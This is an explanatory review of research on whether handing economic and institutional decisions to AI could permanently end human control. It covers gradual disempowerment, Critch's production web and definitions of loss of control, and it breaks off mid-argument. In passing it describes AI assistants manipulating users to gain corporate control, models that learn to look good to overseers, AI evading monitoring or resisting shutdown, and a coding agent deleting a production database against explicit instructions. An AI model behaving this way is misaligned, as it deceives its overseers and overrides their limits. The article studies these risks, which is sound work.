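# Universal deference to AI: is handing economic and institutional decisions to AI systems a safety risk?

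## The argument and the terms it uses

Universal deference to AI would mean that people, firms and governments accept the judgement of AI systems on almost every decision that matters. This could happen without anyone choosing it. A bank might let software approve its loans because the software is quicker than its staff, a ministry might let it sort applications because it is cheaper, and each handover could be sensible on its own. Researchers who study the long-run risks of AI disagree about whether many such handovers together would be dangerous. Some think they could permanently end human control of the future, even if no AI system ever seizes power. Others reply that people can hand over nearly all decisions and stay in charge, or that they will hand over far fewer.

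### The argument in five steps

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart wrote the worry out as a chain of claims in 2024, in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of AI, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In shortened form the chain runs:

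1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. Most decisions will therefore go to AI systems, wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems will often be able to take decisions that nobody gave them as well, because their skill will let them manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. If people do not control the future, it will be bad by human values.

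They give the example of driving a car by hand, which may soon be a disadvantage and rare, and say the same could happen wherever people now use their judgement. They add that AI could be superior in quality of thought, cost or speed, so the argument also applies where AI's judgement is no better than a person's. A system that judged loans slightly worse than a loan officer, at a thousandth of the cost, could still end up making the lending decisions.

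Evidence bears on these claims in different ways. The claim that AI will become better than people at making decisions is a forecast about technology. The claim that decisions will then go to whoever makes them best is a separate forecast about people and institutions. It could fail even if the technology arrives, because a law, a union contract or habit can keep a decision with a person who would decide less well than the AI. The claim that AI systems will take control of decisions nobody handed over is a forecast about what those systems will be able to do. In practice, this may be hard to tell apart from voluntary handover. Grace, Young and Hart quote the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who imagines AI assistants that manipulate their users, receive more and more important tasks, and finally gain effective control of large corporations. But the argument does not require manipulation, because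 in one version people give away every decision voluntarily.

The step from "AI makes most decisions" to "people lose control" depends on what control is, so counting the decisions that software makes will not settle it. A taxi passenger makes none of the driver's decisions and still controls where the taxi goes. The step holds only if control requires more than choosing the destination, or if people hand over that choice too. The argument's last claim is a value judgement about what makes a future good, but it also depends on a factual guess that a future directed by something other than people would not happen to suit them. Someone who thinks a well-run future is good whoever runs it could accept everything else and reject the conclusion.

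Grace, Young and Hart list a key counterargument, that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" in the course of doing what they want. Long experience with software supports this objection to the conceptual step. A navigation program picks every turn, for example, but the driver still chooses the destination. In such cases, though, the owners picked the problem and could judge the result, because the car either arrived or did not. The argument concerns systems that would decide most problems, including which problems to take up, often with results that their owners could not easily judge. Experience with narrow tools is weak evidence about such systems, in either direction.

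### Earlier versions

The idea is much older than today's AI systems. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, considers a machine that learns to win a war game. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, argued that if the rules for winning do not match what the country really wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country. He also recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until it nearly drowns him, though his master returns in time. The article's subtitle adds that machines that learn may develop unforeseen strategies faster than their programmers can follow. In Wiener's account, the danger arises because people give machines the wrong aim and then cannot step in quickly enough,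 not because the machines seek power.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, moved the problem from a single machine to a whole economy. In *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, Christiano (2014) expected that growth would accelerate, probably by a factor of ten or more, that human wages would fall very low, and that human values would no longer be the only values shaping the future. In a passage from the same year that Grace, Young and Hart quote, he wrote that people will find it increasingly difficult to control events directly once machines do nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines. This version of the argument does not depend on machines making errors or having the wrong aims. It is also only about direct control. Shareholders control a company indirectly, and much of the later dispute is about whether people would keep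 indirect control.

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who works on risks from advanced AI, offered an analogy for AI training that makes indirect control look fragile. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and, with no adult allies, must hire someone to run it until he grows up. Many adults apply because the company is worth so much. He can hardly tell from interviews, work trials and references which applicants have his interests at heart and which are merely good at appearing reasonable. In training, people similarly reward an AI system for what looks good to them, and a system much smarter than they are may learn to look good. The analogy supports a narrower point than the five-step argument does. It gives a reason to doubt the counterargument's assumption that superior software would keep doing what its owners want. It also understates the problem in one respect, since the heir expects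 to take over some day, whereas people would have no such prospect if AI systems kept improving.

It is less certain whether Christiano, Cotra and Ngo accept the argument in the form given above. Young's confidence that the people quoted would endorse this use of their words averaged 80%.

### A patient who signs everything

Most of the terms can be defined using the example of a patient who has seen the same doctor for years and signs whatever the doctor proposes. She is the *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf an agent decides, and the doctor is her agent. *Delegation* means letting an agent decide on one's behalf. Her delegation is revocable if she can in practice take the decision back. For that, she needs to have another doctor within reach, be able to get her records, and notice in time if something is wrong. If the nearest other practice is a day's journey away, her delegation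 is not revocable, even if she has a right to change doctors.

*Deference* means accepting the agent's judgement in place of one's own, whether or not one formally has the final say. The patient defers each time she signs a consent form without forming a view, although the law still treats the choice as hers. *Universal delegation* is the willingness to let an agent decide any problem. Someone who lets her doctor decide how to treat her heart condition, but would never ask him how to invest or whom to marry, has delegated only one kind of problem. Nearly all familiar delegation is limited in this way.

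Her signature gives her *formal authority*, the right to decide, while the doctor has *real authority*, effective control over the decision. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew this distinction in 1997 for organisations in general, and Taejin Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, applies it to AI in *Behavioural feasible set* (2026). Real authority goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative, so an AI system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire it while managers keep signing off. Park adds a third party, the vendor that trained the model. A firm can rewrite its prompts and workflows, but it cannot undo the way that training shaped the model's recommendations.

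Park treats that training as a limited budget for moving the model away from its default. If the model recommends one of two options with probability *p*, where *p* is above one half, then reversing the recommendation requires a budget of at least ½ ln[1/(4*p*(1−*p*))], measured as a distance between probability distributions. This minimum is about 0.51 when *p* is 0.90 and 1.61 when *p* is 0.99. In tests on 20 two-option business decisions, a version of Meta's Llama model was much less able to change its recommendation after such training than before it, even where the context gave a legitimate reason to change. Leading commercial models were about as rigid, or more so. The tests used constructed scenarios, not decisions inside working firms, but the results suggest that some of the real authority a manager gives up may pass to another company.

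Park uses "alignment" for the vendor's training itself. This report uses *alignment* more generally, to mean the degree to which a system, whether an AI or an institution, does what the people it exists to serve want. The simplest case is *single-single alignment*, in which one AI system reliably serves the intentions of one principal, as a loyal doctor serves one patient. It doesn't settle what happens when there are many systems and many principals. For example, a ward can be badly run even if each of its hundred doctors fights loyally to get a bed for his or her own patient.

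Some terms fit the clinic example less well. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools, such as a web browser or a payment system. *Disempowerment* is a state in which people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. The trusting patient is not disempowered in this sense, and a whole population of trusting patients need not be either.

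*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), a broad review of research on general-purpose AI, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. This falls short of surrendering one's judgement, and the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The review also describes a clinical study more relevant to delegation, in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they began working with AI support. This is only one study, but people who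 lose a skill will find it harder to take back the decisions that need it.

### Active and passive loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This can happen in two ways. In *active loss of control*, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by evading monitoring or resisting shutdown. In *passive loss of control*, people stop exercising meaningful oversight because they have handed decisions to AI, even though the AI does not resist oversight.

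The fullest description of passive loss of control is in the previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, where Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote of important decisions delegated to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast "to allow for or incentivise meaningful oversight". The word "incentivise" matters because oversight can be possible but not worth anyone's while. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives competitive pressure and strong trust in AI decisions as the main causes. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, also distinguish decisive loss, which is overt and quick, from accumulative loss, which may take years. Their example of accumulative loss is gradual disempowerment, the subject of a much-cited paper by Jan Kulveit and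 colleagues.

Researchers have focused mostly on active loss of control. The 2026 review's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, and its chapter on personal autonomy covers part of the passive kind. There, Bengio and colleagues call it highly speculative that small losses of autonomy could add up to society-wide effects, and they note that no good methods exist for measuring such effects. The two kinds also require different evidence because they arise under different conditions. Active loss requires AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity, whereas passive loss requires no harmful propensity. A test that found a model would always let people switch it off would be reassuring about active loss, but it would not show whether anyone would still be prepared to do so.

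Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, leaves a similar gap in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). In the full study, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. From these they derived three grades. "Deviation" covers harms that people can contain fairly easily, "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as extinction would be. They exclude human disempowerment in a footnote because of its uncertain nature. Their method would have struggled to grade it anyway, because they used economic damage as a proxy for both the severity and the persistence of an event, and people could lose their influence over a growing economy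 without any economic damage to measure.

Stix and colleagues do describe delegation as one way a society becomes vulnerable. On what they call the human-led path, developers and deployers deliberately place highly capable systems in high-stakes settings with wide permissions. On the AI-led path, the systems extend their own access. Either way, a disaster still needs a trigger, which may be a misaligned act or a malfunction, whereas passive loss of control can happen without one.

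### When delegation becomes an existential matter

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defends a definition of loss of control broad enough to include every lapse of oversight, which would make it common. Under this definition, people can lose varying degrees of control to AI far below the level of superintelligence, and the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. This use of the phrase is defensible, but a loss of control in this sense need not be a catastrophe.

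*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which delegation to AI becomes an existential matter only when the means of revising it are permanently lost. The paper is a failure-mode analysis, which examines each route to disaster separately and identifies the barriers that would have to fail along it. The route through delegation has four stages: consequential authority passes to AI systems, meaningful human agency erodes, realistic means of restoring it disappear, and the disempowerment becomes permanent. Delegation alone does not complete this route, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

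According to Sienicki and Sienicki, meaningful agency requires that people have a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape objectives, challenge decisions and change the rules under which AI operates. They don't have to supervise every action or understand every component. Formal authority does not prove that people have this ability, since it could persist after they had lost effective influence.

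Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two quantities. *H* represents how much effective influence people have at a given time, on a range from 0 to 1. *Q* is the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of agency, given that some hazardous process is under way. *H* would be low under a government whose officials approved whatever an AI system proposed. *Q* might still be high if voters could remove that government and its successor could change supplier and rehire staff. Higher values of *H* mean more influence, but the scale is not calibrated. Sienicki and Sienicki also state that a low value of either quantity does not by itself show that the irreversible point has been reached.

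Permanence is hard to test for because it is a claim about the future. An actual case can show at most whether a means of taking the decision back existed, whether anyone could use it, and at what cost. Definitions also differ on how to treat cost. Bengio and colleagues count a case as loss of control if recovery is "extremely costly", whereas the permanence test excludes it as long as recovery is possible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", and notes that even in the impossible cases humanity could survive at the margins indefinitely. The line between the two is not perfectly sharp, because a recovery whose cost no government would ever accept is possible only in theory. This is presumably why Sienicki and Sienicki speak of *realistic* means of restoration.

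Ordinary harm from bad decisions, however severe, falls outside the test. Stix and colleagues mention an AI coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing, and they note that regaining control was simple. An agency that wrongly stops people's pensions can ruin lives, but courts, parliament and the press may still be able to undo the policy. Conversely, a system might decide well for decades while the means of revision disappear, as the staff who once did the work retire, rival suppliers close, and nobody keeps the records a successor would need.

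## How delegation by default could end human influence

An institution can lose the means to take a decision back without anyone intending it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how this could happen to a whole society in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They suppose that AI systems improve steadily, with no sudden jump in ability or coordinated attempt to seize power. They argue that people could still permanently lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture, because all three would gradually stop needing them.

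### Six claims and one premise

The argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems shape everyone's future. At present they are fairly well aligned with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that this will last.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways. They act explicitly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and they have an implicit influence because the systems need human labour and thought.
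3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them become badly misaligned together, people will probably end up disempowered, and may even be unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

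The second claim contains the central premise. People visibly steer a society by voting and shopping, but Kulveit and colleagues think that their implicit influence may matter more. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." A government that lets its workers fall ill collects less tax, and soldiers may refuse a general's order to fire on their own towns. The workers and soldiers restrain the government because it cannot do without them.

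Nobody can test this premise directly, because no economy or state has ever been able to do without people. History supports only a modest version of it. Slave economies depended on human labour and treated the labourers atrociously, so being needed does not secure good treatment. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while still relying on people. They argue that this reliance set a limit, since systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed.

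### Four pressures to delegate

The third claim needs some reason for institutions to stop relying on people. Kulveit and colleagues give four, which a haulage company can illustrate.

The most familiar pressure to delegate is competition. A company that lets an AI system set prices, plan routes and sign contracts can answer a customer in seconds, while a rival whose managers approve every contract answers the next day and loses the business. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind in this way, perhaps until they can no longer compete.

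AI labour is also easy to copy. It takes years to train one good human dispatcher, but a company with an AI dispatcher can run a thousand copies day and night for the price of the computing. Investors therefore have a reason to prefer companies that can grow this way.

Gaps in regulation widen the difference in cost. Employing the human dispatcher is subject to a minimum wage, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax. In early 2025, when the paper appeared, few equivalent rules or costs applied to an AI system doing the same work.

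Finally, people stop investing in human skills. If school leavers expect AI to do the dispatching, few will learn the trade, and the company will not pay to teach them. Human dispatchers then become scarce, so the company needs the AI more. This can start before the AI is good enough to replace anyone, because it depends only on what people expect.

Duvenaud describes a further pressure to delegate that has little to do with profit. Once machines are clearly better at surgery, a hospital that lets a human surgeon operate will look as reckless as one that lets a child operate. A society could come to treat human involvement in important work as irresponsible even if all its members would prefer to keep people in charge.

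Delegation could end human influence without anyone making a mistake. Jason Collins, who has argued for handing more decisions to AI, notes in *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (2026) that a large body of research since 1954 has found that statistical prediction outperforms human judgement in some fields. He thinks society should capture those benefits, but also that competition could extend delegation until people have no part in the decisions.

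The claim about competition is a forecast, which Kulveit and colleagues support with general books on AI and business, not with measurements of firms that dropped human approval. The forecast is most plausible where speed decides who wins a contract, and less plausible where customers, insurers or courts want a named person to answer for the result.

### An invented example

Suppose that firms which have dropped human approval produce 10% of an economy's output and grow by 10% a year, while all other firms grow by 2%. These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. After *t* years the delegating firms' share of output is

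0.1 × 1.10^*t* / (0.1 × 1.10^*t* + 0.9 × 1.02^*t*).

| Year | Share of firms without human approval | Output of all other firms (start = 100) | Growth of the whole economy in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 19% | 122 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 33% | 149 | 4.7% |
| 30 | 52% | 181 | 6.1% |

After about 29 years, the delegating firms produce more than half of all output. By then the other firms produce 81% more than they did at the start, so their managers might reasonably think that business is good.

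The example's main assumptions are that the growth gap lasts for three decades and that no law intervenes. If the delegating firms grew by 5% a year instead of 10%, they would need about 76 years to reach a 50% share. If their advantage disappeared after the first ten years, their share would stay at 19%. The advantage could disappear because the easy gains ran out, or because rivals became nearly as fast while still having a person approve important decisions. A lasting gap probably also requires AI to keep improving, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress.

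Other omitted factors would speed up the shift. A firm that is losing customers can drop human approval itself or be bought by a firm that already delegates. A legislature would have plenty of warning, since growth more than doubles during the shift, but it might not want to stop something that was making the country richer.

Even if delegating firms produced half of output, AI systems would also not necessarily hold half of all influence, because people might still own those firms, set their aims and replace their software. The example shows how human approval could become rare without anyone forcing firms to give it up, but it takes further argument to show that this would lead to disempowerment.

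### Christiano's whimper and Critch's production web

Kulveit and colleagues drew on two earlier lines of thought. One is Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes a slow catastrophe that comes from pursuing what is easy to measure. Trial and error can find the best way to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is soon visible, but it can't show in the same way whether he should vote for her, which depends on the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes people far better at reaching measurable goals, so it widens the gap between their ability to get what they can measure and their ability to get what they want. In Christiano's scenario, police forces would reduce reported crime, at first by preventing crime and eventually by suppressing complaints, and investors would grow richer on paper while losing effective control over resources.

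Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". People might never agree that anything had gone wrong, since they would be getting richer for a while. A state that slowed down would also fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues' fourth claim is similar, and they cite his post when they argue that AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee.

Christiano's post describes what happens if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, which means building AI that tries to do what its operators want. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, however, each AI system may follow its instructions faithfully, so aligning each system with its operator (single-single alignment) does not prevent the outcome. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, Tom Davidson also notes the similarity between the two accounts, though he thinks Christiano may assume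 somewhat worse alignment.

The stronger claim is harder to defend, because faithful AI advisers could warn people about what was happening. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope but doubts it would be enough, since everyone can see a war coming and still fail to prevent it.

The other line of thought comes from Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which describes scenarios where humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. "Multipolar" means that many powerful actors exist at once. In the first scenario, companies buy software to help managers, then let it manage. Companies that don't do this fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another and form what Critch calls a production web, which can run without anyone outside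 it.

Goods become so cheap that no court can find that customers have suffered harm. Even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the web is serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people are sure, they depend on it too much to stop it, and it gradually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen they need.

Critch then varies the story but reaches the same ending. Engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate instead of being bypassed by the companies. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if one member wanders off or someone else takes the lead. The competitive pressure to produce leads to the same outcome whoever carries out each step. If he is right, reforming one company or fixing one AI system would achieve little. But Critch chose the endings himself, so the stories show that the sequence is coherent, not how likely it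 is.

Kulveit and colleagues take the production web from Critch's later paper with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, written in 2023. That paper stresses a pressure missing from Kulveit and colleagues' list of four: automated companies prefer to deal with each other because it is quicker. They also quote Critch's 2024 estimate of an additional 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. He offered this as his belief, not as the result of a model.

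### The economy: losing share and losing bread

Data support the claim that today's economy depends on people. According to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour, a share they describe as remarkably stable for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. These figures overlap because people spend much of what they earn. Most people can buy things because they work, and firms make what those people will buy. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. We can't tell from these figures how far that would go, because they come from an economy in which people still do most of the work.

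Many economists would reply that people can always find something to sell, because even someone who is worse than a machine at every task can gain from trade by doing what they are least bad at. Duvenaud accepts the principle but thinks the cost of dealing with people could exceed the value of their work. Few firms would want to hire twelve-year-olds at a dollar an hour, even if the law allowed it, because supervising them would be too much trouble.

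Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people keep their wealth, and may even grow richer, but their share of the economy and their say in it shrink. The human-approved firms in the invented example follow this pattern, growing by 81% while their share of output falls from 90% to 48%. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. This could happen if AI systems or their owners outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If a family's income doubles while the price of food and housing triples, it can afford only two-thirds as much of both as before, however cheap entertainment has become.

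Two later models support the possibility that labour's share of income could fall while wages rise. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) finds that, in a competitive economy, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on the amount of capital per unit of labour. In all twelve industrialised economies studied, labour's actual share was above that level, so technology that reduced the share would raise wages. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) fits a different model to the 27 European Union countries, and in its baseline version automation also raises output and wages while labour's share of income falls.

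Kulveit and colleagues sketch a path, based on earlier scenarios by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, on which wages grow at first and collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Rising wages would therefore be consistent with their argument, but also with a future in which wages never collapse, so for some years wage figures may not help settle the dispute.

The step from relative to absolute loss has much weaker support. It requires that someone other than ordinary people controls the spending, and that the law lets that party buy what people need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, citing a blog post. They also answer the objection that people could live off their investments with Beren Millidge's example of English landowners, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite a strong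 start. The example shows that old wealth may not keep its influence when growth is fast. But the landowners lost power to other people rather than to machines, and many of them remained comfortable.

Kulveit and colleagues believe that even relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to the ends it chose. Someone who cares only about living standards might disagree.

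### The state without taxpayers and soldiers

States depend on people for money, force and administration. Drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence helped make governments more responsive. A state that wanted productive workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. If AI supplied the revenue, policing and administration, those reasons would weaken.

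Their main evidence is the *rentier state*, a state funded mainly by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on its people's work. Citizens who pay little tax tend to participate less in politics, and the government can use its income to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Profits from AI could have the same effect as oil revenue.

*Resolving the automation paradox* also notes that mineral-rich economies often have low labour shares and poor records of democratic freedom, and warns of similar dangers if workers do not own much of the capital. This correlation does not establish that mineral revenue caused the lack of freedom. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil, and it remained one. The order of events may therefore matter, in which case countries that are already democratic may be at less risk.

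The comparison with rentier states is imperfect. It may understate what would happen to a government that needed no human police, soldiers or officials, because oil states still need them. It may also overstate the effect of AI, because oil lies within a country's own territory, whereas AI profits may go to foreign companies that its government finds hard to tax.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* complicates this account, because most European countries tax labour more heavily than capital and pay for services such as health care and education out of public funds. When automation lowers labour's share of income, government deficits grow. Under present tax rules, the first effect in Europe would therefore be a shortage of money, not a windfall like oil revenue. To become a rentier state, a country would have to change its laws to tax AI profits more heavily, and voters would still have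 real influence at that point. But a government short of money would also be tempted to replace officials with cheaper software, and Kulveit and colleagues list such savings among the incentives for states to adopt AI.

The argument about force rests on less evidence but may be more serious. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security services. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, so a government takes some risk when it mistreats the population they come from. Replacing them with machines would remove this check, and AI surveillance might let a state stop a protest before it started.

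Duvenaud adds that citizens without jobs could become a nuisance to their government. If they lived on a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), their best way to get ahead would be to campaign for a larger payment to their own group, which would give the government a reason to limit their influence. He expects that this gradual loss of influence would probably end in a faster one, such as a coup in a country whose army was already largely automated.

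Elections might continue throughout. Politicians could ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, then vote on the answers. Parliament would keep its formal authority, but AI systems would in practice decide the law.

### Culture, and the evidence from chat logs

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a competition between ideas, habits and beliefs. Until now, these have needed people to adopt them and pass them on, so an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss content could keep such ideas going even if no people held them.

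A cultural pattern can pass from one AI system to another. One example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Companies trained later models on text that included news stories and social media posts about Sydney, and a few lines of prompting could then make another company's model behave similarly. The case is an anecdote, and the harm was slight.

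*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives culture a larger role and calls it the entry point for the whole process, because culture is where people form the values by which they govern the economy and the state. As proof that this is already happening, the paper asserts that recommendation algorithms have radicalised political debate and shifted election results. It cites only one essay from 2014 for this, which is weak support for such a broad claim.

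There is better evidence about individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where the two lead authors work. Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, were also on the team. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Deferring to the assistant was not enough for a conversation to count.

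Severe cases of the most common kind, the distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher when people asked about their relationships or way of life. Some users had the assistant write every message to a romantic partner and tell them how long to wait before sending it. A few later regretted sending them and said the words were not their own.

In feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the change may partly reflect who chose to send feedback. They also found that users approved of these conversations more often than average. Companies use such approval to train their models, so they could end up rewarding the behaviour that encourages people to hand over their judgement. However, the study mostly measured the potential for harm to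 individuals, and it provides no evidence about whether governments or firms are losing control.

### Why one institution might not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a healthy state could restrain a misaligned economy, or that public opinion could restrain both. One is that institutions can influence each other as effectively for bad purposes as for good ones. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both laws and attitudes. AI companies that profit from replacing workers could likewise spend those profits on lobbying against the rules that protect workers, and so increase their profits further.

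Fixing the problem in one area can also move it to another. If the state taxed AI profits and shared them out, households would have money again, but they would depend on the state for it while the state depended less on them. The incentives to adopt AI affect all these institutions at once, so none can be relied on to correct the others.

The first two reasons have precedents, but those precedents also include successful corrections, such as governments eventually restricting tobacco advertising. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues depends on the stronger claim that corrections will fail when several institutions weaken together, which no historical case tests. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds a reason to take that possibility seriously. Humanity has no central authority and no designed way of correcting its course, and it has stayed resilient because its many parts tend to fail for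 different reasons. If most of those parts came to rely on a few similar AI systems, they might fail together.

Other researchers have tried to put such feedback into equations. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, models an institution's capacity to question what AI recommends. If *C* is this capacity, it changes each year according to

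*C*(next year) = *C* × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09*U*),

where *D* is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation, and *U* is 1 if the human capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. An institution that delegated everything and never used its own judgement would lose 17% of its capacity a year, or half in less than four years. As capacity falls, the institution delegates more, which lowers capacity again. In the simulations, institutions reach a point of no return after about 18 years. Standard safeguards, such as registers in which people can contest decisions, delay this to about 25.

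These dates are not forecasts, because Sahoo's equation assumes the decline. It has no term that would let capacity grow, so even an institution that hired and trained new staff could not recover. The rates are also doubtful. Sahoo's sources for the loss of unused skill include a psychology paper called "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". The model is useful mainly for identifying what would have to be measured, which is how quickly institutions lose skills they have stopped using and how quickly they can rebuild them.

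*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers the smaller case of one person with an AI adviser. It measures disempowerment as what the person could have achieved alone minus what they can expect to achieve while acting on the advice, both judged by their original goals. The result is negative if the adviser helps. Under a stated assumption, the person's ability to fall back on their own judgement declines as the adviser's influence grows, even though their goals stay the same. A fixed cap on that influence would limit this part of the loss. The model leaves out advice that changes what people want, and it does not extend to institutions.

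Neither model shows that growing dependence must end in disempowerment, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not claim that it must.

### What the researchers would do about it

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They propose four kinds of work, starting with measurement. Statisticians could record AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, count the major corporate decisions AI systems make, and track the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. These measurements would help with the weakest part of the argument, because existing data cover how much institutions depend on people but not what happens as that dependence falls.

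Kulveit and colleagues next propose limiting AI's influence directly. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions or restrict what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue could pay for human participation in important sectors. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because firms gain more by evading costlier rules, and a country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind countries that don't.

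Taxation has another difficulty, because a state that lives on AI revenue is itself a rentier state, with less need for its citizens' support. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on tokens, the units in which AI models process text, responds by urging governments to pass the tax early, while they still need that support. Acting early would help get the law passed, but it would not stop the state from becoming dependent on the revenue afterwards.

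Sahoo proposes accepting some inefficiency. People would always have to deliberate over some important decisions, even where AI did better, because they lose the ability to deliberate if they never practise it. The constitution would protect the budgets of institutions that work on long-term risks. A country could adopt these measures by itself, but they would slow it down without slowing its competitors.

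Kulveit and colleagues also want to strengthen human influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, and AI outputs that people can understand. They call for research into "ecosystem alignment", the problem of keeping a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems in line with human values. One suggestion is to give people AI delegates that represent their interests faithfully and keep pace with other AI systems. Because this relies on further delegation, it would work only if people could still correct or dismiss their delegates. Duvenaud also sees a political obstacle, since a government has little reason to let its citizens use an AI that would help them organise effectively against it, and may keep the fully loyal versions for itself.

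## The contrary view: why delegation need not be a safety problem

Kulveit and colleagues consider giving people AI delegates as one of several remedies, but doubt it would be enough. Some of their critics think loyal AI would prevent the worst outcome by itself. Others expect people to hand over far fewer decisions than the argument requires, and a few think humanity could lose control peacefully without anything bad having happened. Each of these objections could be right even if the others are wrong.

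### Asking the AI first

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to the paper in the online discussion after its release. He assumes that developers have solved single-single alignment, and that a loyal AI system costs hardly more to run than a disloyal one. He argues that, on those assumptions, institutions might still treat many people badly, but humanity as a whole would not lose control.

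Suppose the owner of a haulage company is about to let an AI system sign all the company's contracts and choose its own successor. She can first ask her personal AI whether she will still be able to replace the system in five years. If the answer is no, she will want different terms to protect her property, whether or not she cares about humanity. Greenblatt expects shareholders, board members and officials to reason in the same way, so his argument relies on self-interest and not on cooperation.

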